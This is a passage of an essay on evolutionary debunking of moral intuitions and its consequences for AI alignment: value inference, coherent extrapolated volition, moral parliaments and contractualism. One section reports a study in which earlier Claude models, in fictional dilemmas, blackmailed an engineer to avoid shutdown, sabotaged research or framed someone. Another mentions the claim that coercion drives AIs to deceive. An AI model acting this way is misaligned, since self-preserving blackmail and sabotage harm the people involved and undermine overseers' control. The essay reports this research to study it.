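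Their first result is almost trivial. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If a man eats an apple every morning, he may love apples, or he may hate them and have a planner that makes him eat one anyway. Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with this by choosing the simplest. The surprising result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work here.

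Three silly explanations are always among the simplest:

- The person values nothing and behaves this way automatically.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always does what they value most.
- The person values avoiding exactly what they do, and always does what they value least.

The proof compares description lengths. The shortest explanation of a person's behaviour is the shortest pair of a planner and a reward function that fits it. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, so the behaviour can be described in hardly more space than the pair. A line or two of code can turn that description into any of the silly explanations, so each of these is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation.

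The same method also produces a rival to a sensible explanation. If you reverse every value and also make the planner act against the values it receives, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. These reversals add almost nothing to the length of the explanation, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's real values from their exact opposite.

The results depend a little on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single character and every other explanation was very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. This is reasonable, because a language that made the true explanation so short would already have that explanation built in.

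They also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is considerably longer than the silly ones. It would have to specify how biased people are in each situation. In one experiment, people offered different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Deciding what counts as a bias takes still more information, because people disagree about what is rational. This part of the argument is plausible but much less certain than the rest. A simple theory of human error could refute it, but the reversed explanation would still be as short as the true one.

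A woman who favours her family shows what this means for moral beliefs. She can help either her brother or a stranger, and she helps her brother unless the stranger would gain more than three times as much. Suppose her brother would gain 10 and the stranger 20. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value she puts on helping her brother | Value she puts on helping the stranger | How she chooses |
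|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and values kin | 30 | 20 | Picks the higher value |
| Impartial, with a bias | 10 | 20 | Triples her brother's figure by mistake, then picks the higher |
| Perfectly irrational, with reversed values | −30 | −20 | Picks the lower value |

She helps her brother in each case. If the stranger would gain 40, she helps the stranger in each case, because 40 is more than 30 and −40 is less than −30. The explanations agree about every other pair of numbers too, so nobody could tell them apart by watching her for longer.

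Simplicity doesn't help us choose between the versions either. The same factor of three appears in the rational woman's values and in the biased woman's reasoning. One version might be a few bits shorter than another, but which one would depend on the programming language.

Asking her would not settle the question, because what she says is also behaviour. If she says that she wishes she treated everyone equally, that seems to favour the bias explanation. But a woman who values her family most might say the same thing to look good, and a perfectly irrational woman would say the opposite of what she wanted to convey. We can reasonably assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they care about, but we cannot infer this from behaviour alone. A brain scan would have similar limits. It might show that she estimates both gains and then triples one of them, but someone would still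 have to decide whether the tripling was a mistake or an expression of love.

Evolution can't settle whether multiplying her brother's gain by three reflects her values or an error. Kin selection may explain why she does it, but the explanation works equally well in either case. Some philosophers who try to debunk partiality call favouritism towards relatives an evolved bias, which already assumes that it is an error. They may have good reasons, such as a belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, but that is a moral belief and can't be inferred from her behaviour or its evolutionary history.

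Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative assumptions. They compare their result to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. A fairly weak one would be that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This rules out the perfectly irrational woman. It doesn't rule out the biased one, because she fails by impartial standards only when the stranger would gain more than her brother but less than three times as much. The weak assumptions that nearly everyone shares therefore rule out absurd explanations but not the disputed ones.

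Resource rationality is a candidate for a stronger assumption. It treats many apparent mistakes as sensible ways for people to get what they want, at least in conditions like those of our ancestors. Armstrong and Mindermann object that inferring values this way would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for. People's use of contraception is a good reason to doubt that they do.

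The result matters in practice because engineers build programs that infer what people want from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. These programs usually assume that people are rational apart from random errors, an assumption that fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A program that modeled the woman as having impartial values but making biased choices would help her by sending her brother's share to the stranger.

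A short principle might still generate people's moral judgements. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, might turn out to predict every judgement of fairness ever made. But that would not show what people value. The tenant who calls a 70–30 split fair might value rewarding bargaining power, or he might value equality and mistake what is usual for what is fair, and the formula would predict his judgement in either case.

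### What AI models add

Language models have changed the argument about complexity, because they can answer moral questions without anyone having written down what people value. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that the complexity of value would make it hard to specify what a machine should aim for. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem was easier than they had thought.

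According to Barnett, they reply that he has misunderstood the argument. They say they always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and thought the hard part was getting it to care about them. He accepts that GPT-4 may not care. But he distinguishes a machine that privately understands values from one that will reliably report which outcomes are good, and he thinks they expected the reporting to be difficult too. He cites Yudkowsky's example of someone whose wish for his mother to be far from a burning building is granted by throwing her out of it. People no longer expect that sort of mistake from a chatbot. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so Barnett's claim about moral judgement is better supported now than when he made it.

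This is fairly good evidence that machines can learn what people say about right and wrong, but not that these judgements have a short description, since GPT-4 is an enormous file that learned from a vast amount of human writing. Barnett doesn't claim that they have one. He takes the complexity argument to show only that machines must learn values instead of having programmers write them in, and he quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a message describing all of a person's judgements could be finite, but not small.

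A tiny model that produced good judgments about unfamiliar moral cases would be better evidence against the thesis. Researchers would still have to separate values from factual knowledge. Judging whether to move an injured man requires some facts about spines, and storing facts of that kind might account for most of the model's size. The useful measure is how much more information the model needs for moral judgment once it has the facts about how the world works.

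Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to language models. These models learn from books and conversations in which people accuse each other of bias, so they can learn the normative assumptions people share, but they also learn the disagreements. A model can learn that some people think a mother should favour her own child and that others call this a prejudice, but its training text doesn't determine who is mistaken.

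Experiments on training are more relevant to whether moral judgements have a common structure. If a few principles lie behind many judgements, a model that learns them should do well in situations unlike those it trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of something close to this at the AI company Anthropic. Earlier versions of its model Claude had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different materials and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training material in tokens (words or parts of words).

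| Training material | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the AI on examples in which it behaved well in dilemmas similar to those in the test helped surprisingly little. Adding reasons to the examples helped a lot. Training it to advise users facing dilemmas of their own worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth of the material, even though the AI only had to talk. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour.

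The content of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

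These results count somewhat against the idea that a machine can learn little about one kind of situation from good behaviour in another. But they do not show that morality has a simple core. Claude had already been trained on a vast amount of writing about ethics, so the reasons may have worked by drawing on that knowledge. The constitution is also a long document rather than a short rule. And hardly anyone thinks an AI should blackmail an engineer, so the tests provide little evidence about questions on which people disagree, such as revenge.

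Later experience at the same company has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carry over much better than others and tested them mainly on older, smaller models. Lindsey was explaining why his team was changing its research, not reporting an experiment, but his account covers a wider range of training than one set of tests could.

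One would expect poor generalisation if values had no simple core, but also if they had one and the training failed to teach it. A student who memorises the answers to fifty sums will fail the fifty-first even though arithmetic has simple rules.

A test of a generating principle would have to use questions on which societies disagree. Researchers could train a model on the circumstances of some societies and their views on revenge, then have it predict other societies' views from their circumstances alone. The records used for the test would have to be absent from all of the model's training data, or it could reproduce memorized answers. Researchers could then compare the model's predictions with those of a rule short enough to state in a paragraph. If the rule did as well as the model, that would be strong evidence for a simple principle. If the model did much better, circumstances would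 still explain a lot of the disagreement, but not through any rule that people had managed to write down.

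## What to recover once some intuitions are discredited

A rule could predict every society's moral judgements without showing which ones people should act on. Anyone who accepts part of the debunkers' case has to decide what to do with the beliefs that remain. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested discounting the suspect intuitions, working out what people would want after more thought, giving weight to several moral views, or adopting a procedure for reaching agreement.

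The belief that people owe more to their own group is a good test of these proposals because it is very common and has a plausible evolutionary explanation. Suppose a town has enough medicine to save either ten of its own residents or twenty people in a town across the border, and most residents think the town should keep it.

### Fitting a simple theory to noisy intuitions

In *Minimal Morality*, the economist Robin Hanson compares moral philosophy to fitting a curve to data points. If the points contain a lot of random error, a curve through every point mostly follows the error, and a simpler curve usually predicts better. Hanson thinks moral intuitions contain a lot of such error, because they change with how someone describes a situation and differ widely within and between cultures. He concludes that people should trust only very simple moral principles.

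A calculation shows why noise is a reason to prefer simplicity. Suppose people rate the strength of duties from 0 to 100, and duties to one's own group really deserve 10 points more than duties to strangers. One researcher averages *n* ratings of each duty separately. If the random error in each rating has standard deviation *s*, the expected squared error of each estimate is *s*²/*n*. A second researcher uses the average of all 2*n* ratings for both duties. This halves the random part of the error, but it also makes the estimate 5 points too low on average for duties to one's own group and 5 too high for duties to strangers, which adds 25 to the expected squared error of each.

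| Noise (*s*) | Ratings of each duty (*n*) | Squared error, two separate averages | Squared error, one average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 40 | 10 | 160 | 105 |
| 40 | 100 | 16 | 33 |

In the second row, the researcher who wrongly ignores group membership gets closer to the truth. So Hanson is right that a simple theory can be the better guide, but its simplicity isn't evidence that it is true. With a hundred ratings of each duty, the more complicated theory does better again.

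The calculation also assumes that the errors are random, but debunkers usually claim that selection pushed everyone's intuitions in the same direction. If group loyalty is a shared bias, collecting more ratings will only make people more confident in the mistake.

Hanson's simplest pattern is that it is usually acceptable for people to do what they want when nobody else cares, such as picking up a dropped pencil. He extends this to the principle that an outcome is better the more people get what they want, which he considers close to both preference utilitarianism and economists' usual standard of efficiency. Under this principle, the residents' loyalty counts only as one more thing they want. The two standards could lead to different decisions about the medicine. A utilitarian would probably send it across the border, where it would save more lives, but economists usually measure wants by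 what people will pay, which favours the richer town.

A commenter on the post doubted that the pencil case was a moral case. This is a serious problem for Hanson, because an egoist, a utilitarian and a man devoted to his clan would all let someone pick up a pencil, so such cases can't show which of them is right when people want different things. In *Why health is not special*, Hanson is more cautious and says only that expecting more error might lead people to principles as simple as utilitarianism.

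### Discounting biased intuitions

Michael Huemer's method is better suited to shared biases. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) accepts that all moral knowledge starts from intuition but thinks that some intuitions deserve much less trust than others. He is suspicious, among other beliefs, of the ideas that people have much stronger duties to their relatives than to other people, that loyalty to one's own society is a virtue, and that human interests count for vastly more than those of animals. He would give more weight to large sets of intuitions that fit together, and less to intuitions that are peculiar to one culture or flatter it, that favour behaviour likely to spread one's genes, or that favour oneself.

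The belief that the town should keep its medicine does badly on most of these tests. But it isn't limited to one culture, since Curry and colleagues found approval of helping one's group in most of the societies they surveyed. Huemer's rules therefore conflict in this case, and he gives no formula for combining them.

Huemer also answers Street's complaint that people can only test contaminated beliefs against other contaminated beliefs. Suppose a detective questions six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two give the same number plate for the getaway car, and the other four give four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can still be confident of the matching plate, because the odds against two witnesses naming the same wrong plate by chance are about 145 million to one.

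Agreement among intuitions supports them only if they arose independently. Intuitions in favour of one's children, one's town and one's country also fit together well, but perhaps only because the same selection pressures produced them all. If so, looking for agreement could protect the intuitions Huemer distrusts. His second reply is that evidence of bias can undermine an intuition without relying on other moral beliefs. That is more useful here, since kin selection would bias people towards their relatives and not towards strangers.

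The intuitions Huemer trusts most are formal ones, which don't call anything good or bad. An example is that when one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. It is hard to see how evolution, culture or self-interest would have biased anyone towards this. Formal intuitions can't produce a morality by themselves, but they can rule out combinations of other beliefs. Suppose Ann and Ben are affected by two acts like this:

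| | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First act | −1 | +2 |
| Second act | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

Many people think it is wrong to harm one person in certain ways just to give someone else a slightly greater benefit. If one act harms Ann in such a way to benefit Ben, and another harms Ben to benefit Ann, then each act is wrong on this view, yet doing both leaves Ann and Ben better off. This conflicts with the formal intuition that if two acts are each wrong, it is wrong to do both. Huemer suggests that we may have to give up the ban on such harm, but he lists several ways to defend it and doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

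Derek Parfit made a related argument about special duties in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose each of two towns holds a medicine that would save ten of its own people or twenty of the other town's. Ten people in each town are saved if both keep their medicine, and twenty if they swap. Loyalty therefore makes both towns do worse by their own standards. But a loyal resident could agree to the swap because it serves her own town, so the case doesn't show that she should care about both towns equally.

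*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) gives a practical reason to distrust simple theories. It imagines a genie that will enforce whatever moral theory you give it, literally and with enormous power. If you told the genie to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground. It could deal with the medicine the same way, by making both towns stop minding who dies. The paper recommends looking instead at what people would want under ideal conditions.

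### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known version of this idea is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would have to work out these wishes from information about people's minds.

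In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In a harder example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing among the things Fred really wants.

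Some loyalty to one's own group would disappear in the same way. A resident might want to keep the medicine because he wrongly believes that the people across the border started the epidemic. Another might hate them and wish she didn't. But a third might know all the facts, hate nobody and simply love her neighbours, and the definition doesn't imply that her loyalty would disappear.

The AI would act only on wishes that cohere. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%, so this is more complicated than a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too unpredictable or contradictory, a newly built AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

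People can share a value and still want incompatible things. If both towns were still loyal to their own people after reflection, each would want the medicine for itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that egoists conflict in this way, since Bob wants things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, and that milder forms of partiality cause the same conflict. The two towns might at least agree on some things the AI should not do, such as forcing parents to neglect their children.

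Reflection might also lead people to different values because they started with different ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist curious about an abstract mathematical pattern. More education might make their goals converge, but the goals they ended up with could depend on who taught them and what they learned first. Yudkowsky accepted that the same person, educated in slightly different ways, would probably design different AIs.

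The order of the steps also matters. *CEV*, a blog post about the proposal, argues that people's wishes become harder to make cohere the further one extrapolates them, and that it would be better to combine the wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. The two orders can give opposite answers. Suppose three people rate the importance of loyalty at 9, 4 and 4 out of 10, and reflection moves any rating above 5 up to 10 and any rating below 5 down to 0. If they reflect first, two of the three reject loyalty completely. If someone averages their ratings first, the result is about 5.7, which reflection moves up to 10.

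Carlsmith calls the idea that people's values would converge if they reflected on them a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He notes that people's mistakes about the physical world make their predictions fail, but nothing similar need happen when they reflect on their values. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who mainly want to prevent suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

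Under Yudkowsky's plan, the AI is supposed to hold back where people disagree, so without much convergence it would have little to do. It would also need a way to decide which of a person's dispositions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it could not learn this from behaviour alone.

### Giving several moral views a say

Someone who can't tell which moral theory is right could assign each a probability. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics* describes a version of the curve-fitting approach that starts with a probability for each theory, based partly on simplicity, then adjusts it to account for people's intuitions and how noisy or biased those intuitions are likely to be. A debunking argument would make a theory less probable without necessarily eliminating it.

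Suppose a mayor thinks there is a 60% chance that everyone's interests count equally and a 40% chance that people owe more to their own group. If she followed only the more probable theory, she might have to treat her own children like anyone else's. A moral parliament, as Toby Newberry and Toby Ord described it in 2021, gives each theory seats in proportion to its probability and lets the delegates bargain. In a parliament of 100, the 40 delegates for group loyalty might give up the medicine in return for leaving parents free to favour their children. If a debunking argument halved the odds in favour of loyalty, from 40:60 to 20:60, its delegates would fall to 25. They would have less bargaining power but could still protect what they cared about most.

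This seems more sensible than following whichever theory is slightly more probable. But the original probabilities are hard to set, because people would presumably base them on the same intuitions that debunkers attack.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what debunking arguments mean for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on appropriate values. They distinguish several kinds of target that developers might aim at, and argue that debunking matters for all of them:

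| Kind of target | Example | What debunking could change |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | What people prefer, or would prefer with full information | People may want the AI to discount preferences that have a discredited origin |
| Procedural | The result of a vote or of a rule for combining preferences | How people vote, whose preferences count, or which procedure is fair |
| Normative | Benefiting all sentient beings | Which values remain, how much each counts, or whether to consider views that had seemed too implausible |

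Developers therefore can't avoid the problem by telling an AI to do whatever people want, and adopting constructivism doesn't avoid it completely either. If a resident would give up her loyalty after learning how it evolved, the facts about evolution are evidence against that loyalty on a constructivist view.

Dale and Saad say that a procedure might exclude preferences thoroughly shaped by discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders. This would be drastic, because applied strictly it could disqualify most residents of both towns and leave the decision to a few people who happened to feel no loyalty, even if they were no better at judging moral questions.

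An AI might also take debunking too far. Developers might train it to reject the belief that humans matter more than other animals, on the grounds that it comes from tribalism. The AI might then reject other beliefs with the same origin, including what Dale and Saad call "warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family". They think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, because people can correct that mistake later, whereas a powerful AI that changed its values too much could cause a catastrophe. This is reasonable as long as the people in charge can recognise the mistake, but overseers who shared the town's prejudice might never notice it.

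Dale and Saad's own proposal is also a parliament, but its members are AIs that reason in different ways, and it can act only if most or all of them agree. They hope that a bad debunking argument would mislead only some members, so that the parliament would do nothing instead of something terrible. In the test they suggest, developers would give three versions of GPT-4 different moral outlooks and show them invented evidence that evolution explains why people think premature death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted no.

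The safety of this arrangement depends on how different the members are. If each has a 10% chance of being misled and their errors are independent, all three will be misled together one time in a thousand. If they share the same weakness, it could happen one time in ten. Three copies of one model, trained on the same text, might be much closer to the second case, although Dale and Saad also suggest using different training data and designs. They admit that a parliament that does nothing when it disagrees would be a bad choice for driving on a motorway. It would also be a bad choice during an epidemic, because people die during the delay.

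### Agreeing on a procedure

Another way to handle disagreement is to look for terms everyone can accept instead of asking whose values are right. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) base a proposal for AI on the psychological theory of resource-rational contractualism. They think people with different values can often find an arrangement that leaves each better off than their best alternative, provided nobody deceives, manipulates or coerces anyone. An AI that aimed at such arrangements would not impose one group's values on the rest.

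The AI would choose between the shortcuts that the psychological theory attributes to people, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation. One way to formalise this is to pick the method with the highest expected value of

Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ − *C*.

Here each Δ*u* is one person's gain compared with what would happen without cooperation, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The Nash bargaining solution maximises this product.

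The formula is flawed because its answer depends on the units. If two people each gain $3 and the method costs $10, the result is 9 − 10, or −1, so the method isn't worth using. In cents, the result is 300 × 300 − 1,000, or 89,000, so the method seems well worth using. The Nash bargaining solution by itself doesn't have this problem, since changing the units doesn't change which arrangement has the largest product.

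Levine and colleagues tested the general idea on four language models using 240 cases, such as whether an AI should open a protected file belonging to a colleague nobody can reach. In half the cases, breaking the usual rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules wrote little but often got these cases wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most, and models told to choose a method first came in between. Levine's team had decided the right answers by asking what would benefit everyone, so the results show that models can reason like contractualists when told to, but they don't show that contractualism gives the right answers.

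The theory's implications for the two towns depend on when they bargain. If they bargain after the epidemic has started, the town with the medicine would lose ten lives by giving it up, so it will refuse unless the other town can offer something worth more. Suppose instead that they bargain beforehand, when each is equally likely to end up with the medicine. Without an agreement, each would save five of its people on average. If they agree to send the medicine wherever it saves more lives, each would save ten on average, so both should accept.

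The result changes again if one town usually holds the medicine. If it does so in four epidemics out of five, it can expect to save eight of its people without an agreement and only four with one, so it should refuse. Impartial terms are acceptable to both towns only if they have similar chances of holding the medicine, or if the procedure makes them bargain as though they did. A procedure that does this already assumes that the two towns matter equally, which the loyal resident denies.

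When even a simulated negotiation would take too much effort, Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI could give everyone's welfare equal weight by default and use other weights where its job calls for them. A hospital's AI, for example, might put that hospital's patients first. Special duties would then survive as roles that people have agreed to, which would keep much of what people do for their own groups. But the residents believe they would owe their neighbours more even without any agreement.

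### Who takes part, and on what terms

An agreement can be fair to everyone who takes part and still ignore the people it leaves out. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If all the affected neighbours consent to a late party on New Year's Eve, an AI that understood the rule's purpose could justify an exception. But someone has to decide how close a neighbour must live to count as affected. Similarly, if only the residents of the first town decide about the medicine, they may all agree to keep it.

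AIs might also have to be parties to the contract. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that forcing advanced AIs to follow human values will drive them to deceive people, and proposes a social contract that benefits both humans and AIs. As an alternative, she considers that AIs might come to share human values by themselves, either because they discover objective moral truths or because morality evolves in the same direction everywhere. A contract doesn't depend on either, but it does depend on bargaining power. An AI that could manage well without people would have a strong fallback, so the Nash bargaining solution would give it better terms.

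People's sense of fairness may not correct for unequal power. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a case from Le Pargneux and Cushman's experiments in which Brian has more potential business partners than George. People thought it appropriate for Brian to put in less effort for the same benefit. The researchers concluded that "combating inequality may require going against some of our moral intuitions".

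According to *Hard bargains and even splits*, people in a range of cultures think it fair to favour the better-off of two parties when the parties are bargaining, and the worse-off when they are not. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman also suggest, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, that these judgments depend on whether bargaining drives the interaction. An AI that treated a shortage of medicine as a negotiation might therefore reach terms that people would call fair, but would have called unfair if it had treated the shortage as a question of how to share the medicine. Choosing between these descriptions is a moral decision that bargaining can't settle.

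If André and colleagues are right that a sense of fairness evolved because it made people attractive partners, that sense is open to debunking too. Someone who rejects group loyalty because it evolved for its usefulness can't simply exempt the intuition that a stronger party deserves more. A contractualist could instead defend the procedure by its results, such as preventing conflict, but would then need a reason to value those results.

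### What each proposal needs to be true

The proposals make different assumptions about morality and about people:

| Proposal | Moral realism | A simple principle | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting suspect intuitions | Needs some truth that intuitions can miss; Huemer thinks it must be objective | Not needed, though Hanson's version ends with one | Not needed |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Not needed | Not needed | Needed wherever the AI is to act |
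| Moral parliament | Not needed, but theories must be more or less credible | Not needed | Not needed, but members must be able to compromise or agree on what to do |
| Procedure for agreement | Not needed | A simple procedure is enough | Needed on who takes part and what happens without a deal, but not on values |

Huemer argues that people who reject realism can't revise common morality very much, because they recognize no independent moral truth that a bias could lead people away from. This is a problem for anyone who uses Street's argument to reject realism and then wants to discard loyalty to one's group as a bias. A constructivist can call the resident's loyalty a mistake only if the resident would reject it after reflecting on her own values. Yudkowsky's approach is therefore more natural for a constructivist, and the resident who simply loves her neighbours might keep her view.

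Several of these proposals leave the medicine where it is when people can't agree. Yudkowsky's AI waits, Dale and Saad's parliament does nothing, and in a negotiation the town that already has the medicine keeps it. Ten residents then live and twenty people across the border die, although nobody has shown that the residents were right to favour their own town. Huemer's method is more likely to send the medicine across the border, but only if the debunking argument against group loyalty is strong enough to justify letting ten neighbours die.
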